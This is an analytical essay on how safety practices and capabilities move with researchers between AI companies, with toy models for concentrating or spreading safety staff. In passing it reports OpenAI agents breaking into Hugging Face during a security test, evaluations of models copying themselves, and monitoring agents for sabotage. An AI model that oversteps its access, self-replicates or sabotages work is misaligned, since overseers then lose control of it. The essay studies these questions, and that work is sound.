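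RLHF meets the first two conditions but not the third. The method was published in 2017, and three of the paper's six authors worked at DeepMind, so a rival already had it. The founders' experience probably saved Anthropic time. Anthropic's paper came out too soon after OpenAI's to be a copy, and the two methods differed. Anthropic retrained its models roughly every week on fresh feedback, trained them to refuse harmful requests as well as to be helpful, and skipped a stage that OpenAI had used.

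The method was also commercially useful. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF made small models worse at many standard tests but generally made large ones better, and that it improved the programming of models already trained on code. They concluded that aligned models would probably be easier to use and deploy, so there was "little reason" to release any other kind. OpenAI also used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

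People in the safety field still disagree about whether RLHF helped safety more than capabilities. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, has argued that other people would have developed RLHF anyway and that training on good examples would have worked nearly as well at the time. His "wild guess" is that his work at OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT did as much for capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano attributed more of ChatGPT's success to a simple chat interface that anyone could use. If Habryka is right, Anthropic's founders took a capabilities method with them, even though it began as a safety method.

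### Experience of training very large models

Anthropic's founders also knew how to train very large models. Amodei had co-led the OpenAI team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3. The journalist Karen Hao reports that he pushed to train GPT-3 on 10,000 of Nvidia's most powerful chips, when many researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. In January 2020 several of the future founders published what they called scaling laws, which describe how a language model's prediction error falls as the model grows. When data and computing power aren't the limit, the error L depends on the number of parameters N (the adjustable values inside the model) roughly as

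L ∝ N^(−0.076)

A model with ten times the parameters has about 16% less error. Anyone could read the formula that predicts this, but knowledge of how to keep a training run going on thousands of chips when some of them fail is mostly tacit.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, about a year after its founding. By February 2022, EleutherAI, a largely volunteer group, had used published descriptions of GPT-3 to build a model with 20 billion parameters. The largest model in Anthropic's RLHF paper had 52 billion. The gap may partly reflect the founders' experience, but Anthropic also had far more money. Still, knowledge of how to train large models is the most plausible case of know-how that moved with people, because much of the engineering was unpublished and Anthropic needed it immediately.

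Geoffrey Irving's move from OpenAI provides more direct evidence. He led safety research there before joining DeepMind in October 2019. According to Hao, he soon circulated a memo he had brought from OpenAI, which argued for scaling up language models. His move therefore brought a capabilities idea to a rival. But DeepMind put more resources into language models only after GPT-3 appeared the following year, which suggests that GPT-3's results persuaded it more than the memo had.

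### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published policy that ties dangerous model abilities to required safeguards. The idea spread through the industry within a year, in this order:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy. A week later ARC Evals, the group that became METR, publishes a general proposal for such policies |
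| October 2023 | Before the Bletchley Park summit, leading companies publish their safety policies at the UK government's request |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a first version of its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework. Days later, 16 companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks |
| January 2026 | A Californian law requiring large developers to publish frameworks takes effect |

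Anthropic published first, but it credited ARC Evals with originating the idea and helping to develop its policy.

Hiring explains little of why OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies like Anthropic's. OpenAI's framework covered cyberattacks, persuasion, models acting autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to the newsletter Obsolete. Aleksander Madry, the first head of the team responsible for it, came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, not from Anthropic. OpenAI could read Anthropic's policy, and the UK government was already asking for something similar. Google DeepMind had a larger number of public examples to follow, and the Seoul summit gave it an obvious deadline.

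People who had changed employers helped create the idea. Beth Barnes, who led ARC Evals, and Christiano, who founded the nonprofit that housed it, had both worked at OpenAI. In October 2023, while a trustee of the body that helps choose Anthropic's board, Christiano publicly encouraged other companies to adopt such policies. But OpenAI had no framework when either of them left, so the idea does not meet the first condition. They developed it outside OpenAI, which then adopted a version of it.

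The dates also don't show how well each company follows its framework. A company can copy a rival's list of dangerous abilities in a few weeks, but building reliable tests for them will take much longer, and experienced recruits may matter more at that stage.

### Safety leaders who moved between companies

Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2024 is the strongest case of a researcher continuing the same safety work at a new employer. Leike had co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which studied how to control future AI systems more capable than people. Lazzaro (2024) noted in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* that his new job sounded almost identical. Leike announced that his new team would study how people can supervise AI whose work is too complex for them to check, how a strong model can learn from a weaker one's judgements, and how to automate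 alignment research.

Anthropic later worked on all the problems Leike said he would work on when he joined, including in the project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues described earlier. It could have taken up one of them, learning from weaker models, without hiring anyone, because OpenAI had published a paper on it in December 2023. But since Leike announced these plans on joining, his move is a more likely explanation than the paper. OpenAI had just disbanded the superalignment team, so the work may have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic more than it spread.

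John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led alignment work there, joined Anthropic in August 2024. By February 2025 he was leaving for the startup Thinking Machines Lab, as Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup*. Singh and Agrawal found that colleagues take years to pick up an inventor's ideas, so Anthropic's staff may have learned little from Schulman in six months.

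In January 2026 Andrea Vallone, who had founded OpenAI's model policy research team, joined Anthropic's alignment team. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* reports that she had spent the previous year studying how models should respond to users who seem emotionally dependent on them or show signs of mental illness. Anthropic may well change how Claude handles such conversations, but lawsuits and Senate hearings were already pushing AI companies to do that.

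In February, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from an Anthropic safety team as its head of preparedness, a job it had advertised with a base salary of up to $555,000 (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire*). He held the post for about six months. In August, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team, which the company disputes (Engadget, 2026, *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*). No one disputes that senior staff in separate areas, such as cybersecurity and biology, now share the work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

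OpenAI also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework that month. Scandinaro, who came from Anthropic, may have influenced the new rules, but OpenAI would have had to change its rules whoever held the job. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that the company's Astra model had come close to the framework's "critical" threshold for cyberattacks.

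More cases may follow. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists several other people who had held senior safety or ethics posts and left OpenAI around the same time, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams.

Lilian Weng's return to OpenAI is harder to classify. She led safety work there before leaving in 2024 and co-founding Thinking Machines. According to The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health*, she left the startup in July 2026, saying the workload was damaging her health, and OpenAI confirmed within two days that she was coming back. Her new subject is recursive self-improvement, or using AI models to build better ones.

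It is too early to look for any practice that Weng brought from Thinking Machines. If her job is mainly to speed up AI development, she has taken her safety experience into capabilities research without any knowledge leaking to a rival. But OpenAI also treats self-improvement as one of the risks its preparedness staff must assess, and Scandinaro reportedly moved on to study its implications. The subject of Weng's job therefore doesn't show how much of it is safety work.

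### Researchers who left for nonprofits and governments

Some safety researchers have left AI companies for organisations that don't build frontier models. Christiano ran OpenAI's language model alignment team before moving to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit (Filan, 2021). Barnes started ARC Evals there to test whether models could act on their own in dangerous ways, for instance by copying themselves to other computers. ARC Evals tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released the model in March 2023. People who had left OpenAI developed this practice elsewhere, and the company used it by giving them access to its model, without rehiring them.

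Irving's career shows the same pattern as Leike's. At OpenAI in 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems to debate each other in front of a human judge, on the theory that a flaw in an argument is easier to spot once an opponent has pointed it out. Researchers at DeepMind started working on debate soon after Irving arrived, and so did the UK's AI Security Institute soon after he became its chief scientist. That this happened twice makes coincidence less likely, though the idea was public and both organizations could have taken it up without him.

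Christiano also went into government, becoming head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. At the time, both institutes relied largely on companies' cooperation, so neither researcher could simply order a former employer to adopt a practice.

Others share what they know publicly. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies should operate like nuclear plants. Regulators and rival companies could read his article, but confidentiality terms may have limited what he could reveal about OpenAI.

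### Why capabilities might spread more easily

Researchers' moves arguably spread capabilities advances more readily than safety practices. A rival will pay for a cheaper training method because it can use the method at once and measure the savings. A company-wide safety practice needs other people's approval and help, as explained earlier, and often a budget. For example, OpenAI's new monitoring reportedly adds about 20% in computing overhead, so a recruit who knows how to build such a system still has to persuade someone to pay for it.

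A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a new practice needs approval from k people, each of whom agrees with probability p, independently of the others:

chance of adoption = p^k

If each manager independently has a 70% chance of approving a new practice, a training method that needs one manager's approval has a 70% chance of adoption. A safety rule that needs approval from the heads of research, product, security and finance has a 24% chance. These numbers are invented, and real managers influence each other, but a practice that needs more people's consent will generally be harder to introduce.

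OpenAI never gave its superalignment team the resources it had promised, according to Lazzaro. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that people focused on safety and preparedness were "being increasingly marginalized". If established safety staff had trouble getting resources, a newcomer would probably have had more trouble. Researchers also depend on their colleagues, as did the stock analysts whose performance fell when they moved alone.

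But safety practices can also spread without a researcher moving, because companies often publish them. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes one of Anthropic's best-known safety methods. A model criticises and revises its answers according to a list of written principles, and is then trained to be harmless using an AI's judgements in place of human ones. Any rival could try this without hiring anyone from Anthropic. The method also depended on a team. According to the paper, Jared Kaplan developed the main ideas with three colleagues, while others built the training system and the tests.

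Customers can also create demand for safety. Mandeep Singh, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, told Tang that Anthropic's focus on guardrails and its AI constitution had helped it win business customers. Rivals that see this have a commercial reason to do the same.

A senior recruit may also arrive with authority. In the example above, if a respected head of safety raised each manager's chance of agreeing from 70% to 90%, the chance of adoption would rise from 24% to 66%. In July 2026 OpenAI decided to have one executive oversee both research and safety (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*). The company's president, Greg Brockman, said the wider restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to the technology news site CTech. Putting one executive in charge of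 both could make safety rules easier to introduce, because the person who wants them would also control the research. It could equally force that executive to choose between safety and speed.

On balance, the cases fit the asymmetry argument on company-wide procedures but not on research agendas. Leike's and Irving's agendas seem to have moved with them, probably because a small team can pursue an agenda without changing how the rest of the company works. None of the moves clearly brought a new release rule or testing requirement to another company. Frameworks did spread within months, but publication and government pressure explain that better than hiring does.

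### Whether safety-minded founders sped up the race

Some critics in the safety community go further and argue that Anthropic's founders did more to speed up AI development than to make it safer. They argue that the founders, while at OpenAI, showed rivals what to do by scaling up GPT-3 and publishing the scaling laws. According to Hao, Google's leaders had turned down a proposal to pool the company's computing power for one giant model, and changed their minds only after ChatGPT came out. The founders then created another competitor. In 2023 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could read about 75,000 words at once, more than ChatGPT could, and in 2024 it was early to release a model that could operate a computer by itself.

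The usual defence is that someone else would soon have scaled up language models anyway, and that safety researchers need powerful models to study. Anthropic also showed some restraint at first. It says it held back the first version of Claude in 2022 for use in safety research, and that it generally doesn't publish research that would advance capabilities. ChatGPT came out before Claude was publicly available, so Anthropic's products didn't start the boom. The charge is therefore stronger against the founders' work at OpenAI than against their decision to leave.

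Anthropic's main argument is that it can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its good practices to avoid looking careless. Its best evidence is the spread of safety frameworks. OpenAI published one three months after Anthropic did, and Google DeepMind published its own five months after that. Government pressure makes it hard to say how much credit Anthropic deserves, but its framework did give governments and rivals a working example.

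The charge and the answer could both be true, since Anthropic may have led rivals to adopt frameworks while also pushing them to release more capable models sooner. There is no agreed way to weigh a better testing policy against a year less to prepare. Anthropic's answer also depends on rivals copying what they can see, so it would hold even if no researcher ever changed employer.

### A study that could settle the question

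The large studies of AI researchers' careers described earlier can't show what spread when safety researchers changed employers, because none of them separates safety researchers from others or records which safety procedures a company follows.

A fuller version of the before-and-after comparison suggested earlier would start with a list of safety practices and, for each senior safety researcher who changed employer, identify those the new employer lacked. It would exclude any that a law required or that the new employer could have learned from a publication. If moves spread practices, the new employer should later adopt more of the practices the old employer had than of those it didn't.

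The study would then do the same for training techniques and researchers who work on capabilities. If T and S are the shares of techniques and safety practices that new employers adopt within a year, then

asymmetry = (T_had − T_lacked) − (S_had − S_lacked)

In an invented example, each of the four groups contains 20 items. The new employers adopt 12 of the capabilities techniques that the old employer had and 3 of those it lacked, or 60% and 15%. They adopt 8 of the safety practices that the old employer had and 3 of those it lacked, or 40% and 15%. The difference is 45 percentage points for capabilities and 25 for safety, so the asymmetry is 20 points in favour of capabilities. But the standard error is about 19 points, so a result this large could easily be chance. With ten times as many moves of each kind, the standard error would fall to about six points if the moves were independent.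 They wouldn't be fully independent, because so few companies are involved.

Non-competes could help show whether a researcher's move caused a practice to spread. If a rival adopts a Google DeepMind practice while its recruit from DeepMind is still waiting out a non-compete, the recruit's arrival can't be the cause. The move becomes a much more convincing explanation if adoption regularly comes soon after researchers start work, however long they had to wait.

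Getting the data would be the hardest part. Companies would have to show researchers their internal rules, including those they had dropped or ignored, and the dates when they introduced each training technique. They would be especially reluctant to share the techniques, since they sue each other over those trade secrets. The researchers could publish only the totals, or start with safety practices alone. That smaller study could show whether safety practices spread when people change employers, but not whether capabilities spread more than safety practices do.

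## The case for gathering safety researchers and the case for spreading them

If people who know safety practices rarely bring them along when they change jobs, it matters a great deal which companies those people work for. Some researchers think the field gains most from gathering its best people at one careful company. Others want a capable safety team at every company that might build a dangerous system. They disagree mainly about how well anyone can predict which company will lead, how much a small team can achieve, and how long a safety team is likely to last.

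### Anthropic or Google DeepMind

In *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, Mark Xu argued for spreading safety researchers out, soon after Google DeepMind opened a safety team in the San Francisco Bay Area. Xu thought DeepMind could well build the most capable models, since it has many talented people and owns a lot of computing power. Anthropic rents its computers, and might lose access to them if a supplier started a serious AI effort of its own. Xu concluded that anyone worried about dangerous AI should want DeepMind to have a strong safety department.

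Researchers' own preferences may work against this. Xu considered Anthropic's safety culture stronger than DeepMind's, which makes Anthropic a more pleasant place for most safety researchers to work, though not necessarily where they would be more useful. Xu had also heard second-hand that many people joined Anthropic without considering DeepMind. Some of them may have wanted to live in California, and the new team removed that reason for ruling out DeepMind.

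Xu accepted that a safety researcher at DeepMind might get less done because of politics and bureaucracy. That would be a serious drawback if researchers mainly do good through their own research, but Xu thought it more likely that they do good in other ways, such as by influencing the company.

Several people disagreed. One guessed that Anthropic gives each safety researcher substantially more computing power, and added that strong researchers may improve faster when they work together and criticise each other's ideas. DeepMind is also larger and more bureaucratic, so a researcher who wants to influence a company might have more success at Anthropic. Another critic, who had spent at least tens of hours studying both companies' cultures, thought DeepMind was beyond fixing. This critic thought Anthropic wasn't good enough yet either, but might become "the one actually good scaling lab".

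DeepMind had defenders too. One noted that its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had backed an international AI project modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. This person added that DeepMind's governance team had written about international coordination, on which Anthropic had said very little, but conceded that Google has the final say. A member of DeepMind's alignment team agreed with Xu and invited people to apply.

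Published alignment research is useful wherever it comes from, so a researcher's choice of employer would matter much less if everyone published everything. But researchers tend to publish less after moving to industry, and each company decides which safety results to release.

### A model with four companies

One critic thought the choice between gathering and spreading safety researchers depended on whether safety inside a company is more like an O-ring or Swiss cheese. In an O-ring process, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, one bad part ruins the whole. In a Swiss-cheese process, several imperfect layers give protection, and harm gets through only where their holes line up.

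The Swiss-cheese view implies diminishing returns. Say that each extra researcher removes about 4% of whatever chance remains that a company's safety work is inadequate. With n researchers, the chance that its safety is adequate is

P(n) = 1 − e^(−n/25)

The O-ring view implies increasing returns. Say that safe release requires both good training and good monitoring, and that each succeeds with probability n/100. Both have to succeed, so

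P(n) = (n/100)²

Suppose there are 100 safety researchers and four companies. Gathering puts all 100 at one company, and spreading puts 25 at each. With diminishing returns, a company with 100 researchers has a 0.98 chance of adequate safety and one with 25 has a 0.63 chance. With increasing returns, those chances are 1 and 0.06. A company with no safety researchers has no chance in either case.

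| What a good outcome requires | Gather (diminishing returns) | Spread (diminishing returns) | Gather (increasing returns) | Spread (increasing returns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four companies are safe | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | almost 0 |
| The leading company is safe, and everyone knows which it will be | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.06 |
| The leading company is safe, and it could equally be any of the four | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
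| At least one company is safe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.23 |

The case for spreading is strongest if a disaster at any company would be a disaster for everyone, because gathering then leaves three companies with no protection. The case also holds if only the leading company matters, nobody can predict which company that will be, and returns diminish, which is the combination Xu's argument relies on. If returns increase instead, the result for spreading with an unknown leader falls from 0.63 to 0.06, below the 0.25 that gathering gives in both cases.

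The case for gathering safety researchers at one company requires either that we can predict which company will lead or that each added researcher contributes more than the last. Wanting at least one good company is not a reason to gather them unless returns increase in this way. With diminishing returns, each of the four companies fails with probability e^(−1), so the chance that all four fail is e^(−4), the same as for a single company with all 100 researchers.

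Most people have some idea which company will lead but aren't certain. If one company has a 50% chance of leading and the other three share the rest equally, the best division of 100 researchers under diminishing returns is about 46 at the favourite and 18 at each of the others. The chance of a safe leader is then 0.68, compared with 0.63 for an even split and 0.49 if all 100 work at the favourite. Putting everyone there makes sense only if its chance of leading is above about 95%, and nobody can be that confident about which company will lead in frontier AI.

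The model can also be used to test the objection that safety researchers get less done at DeepMind. Suppose researchers are only half as effective at three of the companies as at the fourth. If each company is equally likely to lead, splitting the researchers evenly still gives a 0.45 chance of a safe leader, compared with 0.25 if they all work at the fourth company. Lower productivity at the other companies therefore justifies placing more researchers at the fourth, but not all of them.

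A moderate imbalance lowers the average chance only slightly. The 2025 list had 40 safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. If those three were equally likely to lead, the first formula would give an average chance of 0.65, compared with 0.68 if the same 85 people were split evenly. The difference would be larger if Anthropic's actual share were higher than its share on the list.

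All these numbers depend on an invented scale, since nobody knows whether 25 researchers is a lot or a little for this purpose. The model also leaves out what researchers learn from other companies' publications. It assumes that enough research guarantees adequate safety, but a company with 100 excellent safety researchers could still release a dangerous system if its executives overruled them.

### Small teams at less careful companies

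With diminishing returns, the first few safety researchers at a company are much more valuable than later ones. In the model, the first ten raise a company's chance of adequate safety from zero to 33%, while the last ten, from 90 to 100, add less than one percentage point. With increasing returns, the first ten add one point and the last ten add 19.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the nonprofit Redwood Research, described what those first ten might do in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). He imagined a company that is rushing to build powerful AI and mostly doesn't worry about losing control of it, but employs about ten people who do. They can't make the company slow down, but they might be able to monitor its AI agents for signs of sabotage or collect evidence that a model is misbehaving, as long as their measures take few resources and don't annoy their colleagues. Researchers outside the company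 can help by developing methods that the ten could adopt with little work.

This aim is more modest than the adequate safety in the model, and more realistic for a small team, which would rarely get approval for a rule that delays releases. There is also plenty of room for such teams. The Bloomberg estimate of early 2026 put xAI's safety staff at only two or three, so adding ten people would multiply that number several times over and make much more difference than adding ten at Anthropic.

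Joining such a company may carry a personal risk. Xu warned that after an AI disaster short of extinction, the public might see anyone who had worked for a leading AI company as corrupted, much as some climate campaigners see people who joined oil companies to reduce their emissions. One reply cited the later careers of Christiano, Irving and Barnes as counterexamples. But their careers don't test the warning, because no such disaster had happened when they left AI companies.

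A few respected safety researchers can also make a careless company look more responsible than it is. This drawback of spreading people, which the model leaves out, would be greatest where the researchers have the least influence.

### Joining Anthropic despite the costs

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, before moving to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. When he announced the move, he listed several ways in which Anthropic's large share of safety researchers could do harm:

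- People who work together may come to think alike.
- They may be less willing to criticise Anthropic in particular.
- Status within the field may come to depend too much on working there.
- Some of them would be more useful elsewhere.
- The field becomes too exposed to the failure of one organisation.

Carlsmith thought these drawbacks were real and advised others to weigh them, but he joined anyway. He considered the work on Claude's character unusually important and a good fit for his skills, and there was no equivalent post for him elsewhere. He also expected to benefit from colleagues with similar concerns. More generally, he thought a frontier company could do some useful things better than outsiders could, such as studying the most capable models and publishing the results, setting an example of careful testing, and supporting regulation with the authority of an industry leader.

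He judged that the world was better off with Anthropic than without it, but acknowledged that the comparison depends on what its staff would otherwise be doing. If Anthropic's safety researchers had instead worked for other companies, nonprofits and governments, the world without Anthropic might be better than he imagined.

Carlsmith's reasoning can be right for one person even if the field as a whole would do better with its researchers spread out. In the model with diminishing returns, the next researcher adds about 2.7 times as much at a company with 15 safety researchers as at one with 40. If the two companies are equally likely to lead, an interchangeable researcher should join the smaller team, but a specialist who would be three times as useful at the larger one should go there. The risk is that too many people will consider themselves exceptions, especially when the larger team also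 offers better colleagues and more valuable shares.

Uniform thinking is hard to measure from outside, but people who have worked at these companies describe it. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left the company that April. He said that what counts as a reasonable view at a company depends on what the majority thinks and on the incentives people face, so he was not surprised that AI companies conclude that their winning the race would be good for humanity. Kokotajlo was a critic of OpenAI by then, but his explanation would apply equally well to a company full of safety researchers.

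The evidence on reluctance to criticise is more mixed. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that several other colleagues endorsed Coxon's concerns. Having many safety researchers in one place may have made speaking up easier, since a critic among sympathetic colleagues is less isolated than one of ten safety researchers at a careless company.

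Still, the people who spoke may not be typical. Hubinger is senior and well known, so Anthropic would find him hard to replace. It is also safer to agree that the whole industry lacks a plan than to publicly oppose a particular decision by one's own managers. Carlsmith negotiated his freedom to write before he joined. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write about anything else if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. A new graduate is unlikely to get such terms.

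A large group of researchers can also change what their company does. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had criticised. Staff say they also helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with legislators, and it later backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company ultimately bases its policies on what it sees in its own technology. The researchers have influence partly because they are scarce, and a company that ignores them may lose them to a rival. That threat works only if other companies want to hire them, so gathering safety researchers at one employer would give them more allies but less bargaining power.

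### How long OpenAI's safety teams have lasted

Most of the public evidence on whether safety teams last comes from OpenAI, which has closed or reorganised several in little more than two years. When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023, it promised the team 20% of the company's computing power. It closed the team less than a year later, which Fortune (2024) called a "swift downfall" for work that OpenAI had presented as critical to the future of civilisation.

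| Date | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment closes after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, leave |
| October 2024 | The AGI Readiness team closes when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigns |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment closes after 16 months, and its leader, Joshua Achiam, becomes "chief futurist" |
| July 2026 | Achiam resigns, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, leaves days later |

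The dates come from The Next Web and Gizmodo, which both overstate Mission Alignment's resemblance to Superalignment by calling it the successor. OpenAI created Mission Alignment to promote its stated mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits everyone, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team had only seven people, all of whom moved to other teams. Its closure, like the later division of the preparedness team's work, is better evidence of how often OpenAI reorganises than of how much alignment research it does.

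When Heidecke left, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, explained that coordinating safety work had become harder because the company was training models faster and releasing them at shorter intervals. Gizmodo noted that there was no direct evidence of a worse motive, such as wanting to remove obstacles to new products. Even if Chen's explanation is right, a researcher who joins an OpenAI safety team can't count on the team existing two years later.

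Staff losses at OpenAI in 2024 were more serious than the closures alone suggest. Kokotajlo, a former employee, estimated that about 30 people there had worked on the long-term safety of highly capable AI, and that about 16 remained by August. He described the departures as individual decisions by people who were giving up, not a coordinated protest, though he couldn't speak for everyone's reasons. Some of those who stayed after Superalignment closed moved to teams where they could do similar work, and other OpenAI staff worked on the safety of its current products.

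Many who left OpenAI stayed in the field. Goldman names eight people who had left besides Sutskever and Leike. Six of them appear on the METR recruiter's list of experienced safety researchers at Anthropic, and a seventh, John Schulman, worked there for about six months. OpenAI's difficulty in keeping safety researchers therefore helped concentrate them at Anthropic. The departures also show why having more than one employer matters, because people who lost confidence in OpenAI could continue their work elsewhere.

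Adding a risk of closure to the model quantifies Carlsmith's worry about relying on one organisation. Gathering and spreading tied at 0.98 in the case where one safe company is enough and returns diminish. If each company also has an independent 50% chance of closing its safety team before the work produces results, gathering gives 0.49 and spreading gives 0.78.

But the risk may not be equal. If the company where researchers gather has a 10% chance of closing its team, while the other three still have a 50% chance, gathering gives 0.88 and spreading gives 0.86. People who favour Anthropic usually think it is much less likely than its rivals to abandon safety work. Its record so far supports this view, but it has been a listed company only since November 2026, and OpenAI's safety staff also had reason for confidence in 2023.

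### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which examined the incident with Redwood Research. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

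OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said each had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a company statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not disclosed what information the three mishandled or how.

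The researchers reject this account. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He said he had never shared the company's intellectual property. Wang said she was told the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and that its IT staff had not removed it when she asked.

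On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They denied leaking concerns about the company's Astra model to *The Information*, a technology news site, and urged OpenAI to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or reducing outside auditors' access. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluation. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment on the dismissals. In November OpenAI announced an agreement for METR to work inside the company.

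The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. OpenAI may have a strong case but be unable to publish it without revealing more confidential information, or it may have used real but minor violations as a pretext. Both could be partly true, and the reasons may differ among the three. Wang's dispute, as she describes it, has little to do with outside evaluators.

Even so, the case shows that employees who work with outside evaluators are vulnerable. An evaluator can't investigate an incident without confidential details, so the company's contact has to keep deciding what to share. A manager who later disagrees with a decision can call it a breach of policy. The three researchers warned that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak up. If so, the lack of published detail would make the problem worse, because employees who don't know what conduct led to a dismissal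 will probably share less than the rules allow.

Written rules about what an evaluator may see would protect both sides, especially if someone other than the employee's own manager settled disputes about them. Competition between employers also protects safety researchers, because one who is dismissed can look for work at another AI company, a nonprofit or a government institute. If most safety jobs were at one company, everyone there would know that losing theirs could end their career.

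### Shares as a conflict of interest

Most safety researchers at AI companies also have a financial interest in their employers. A hypothetical researcher with $4 million in company shares would lose $200,000 if they recommended delaying a model and the delay lowered the share price by 5%. If the right advice were to stop developing frontier models altogether, the researcher could lose nearly all of the $4 million.

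When Carlsmith announced his move, one critic argued that someone who helps judge whether Claude is safe should not stand to lose a large sum if it isn't. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real conflict. He decided to accept the shares for the time being, partly because he could donate much of their value and partly for personal reasons such as security, family and the freedom to fund his own projects. He planned to manage his finances so that he could leave comfortably even if the shares fell, and said he might give them up later.

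Another Anthropic employee, who also held shares, reported never thinking about them when arguing internally for something that would cost the company money. A critic replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to simply believe this account, but thought other pressures were much stronger, including colleagues' opinions, a secure and prestigious job, and reluctance to hurt people's feelings. If so, banning shares would remove only a small part of the bias, and gathering safety researchers in one place could make the larger part worse.

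Some employees have promised their shares to charity. One described a legally binding pledge to give away half, and said that Anthropic matches relatively early employees' donations three to one, on up to half of their equity, and later employees' donations one to one, on up to a quarter. A pledge makes an employee's own wealth less dependent on the share price but doesn't necessarily reduce the conflict of interest. If the researcher with $4 million pledged half and the company matched it three to one in shares, charities would receive $8 million. Before the pledge, a 10% fall in the share price would have cost the researcher $400,000. Afterwards, it would cost the researcher $200,000 and the charities $800,000, so a researcher who cares as much about the charities as about their own wealth would have more reason to protect the price.

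If safety researchers alone gave up their company shares without compensation, they would earn far less than capabilities researchers with similar skills, and some would change jobs. A company could instead pay safety staff the same total in cash, so that their pay no longer depended on the share price. But they would still depend on the company for their salaries, and executives, who have the most shares and the most influence, would still have the same conflict of interest.

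Holding shares may help a researcher persuade colleagues. One participant in the discussion noted that an employee who calls for a costly delay can point out that they will lose money too. Shares probably make a researcher less persuasive to the public, because many people already suspect that AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products to make the products sound powerful. A researcher without shares is therefore easier to believe when testifying before a legislature.

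Coxon gave up his equity when he left Anthropic, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. His decision shows that equity doesn't always stop a worried researcher from leaving, though one case is no measure of how many others stayed or kept quiet because of theirs.

Anthropic's listing raised $81.3 billion, and a separate private share sale raised another $26 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Once employees are free to sell, safety researchers can reduce their conflict of interest by putting their money elsewhere. Those who keep their shares can see every day how the market values the company's decisions. The listing may also affect where new researchers go. Nolan (2026) writes in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic is losing allies in the safety movement that helped build it. People who trust the company less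 have more reason to consider other employers.

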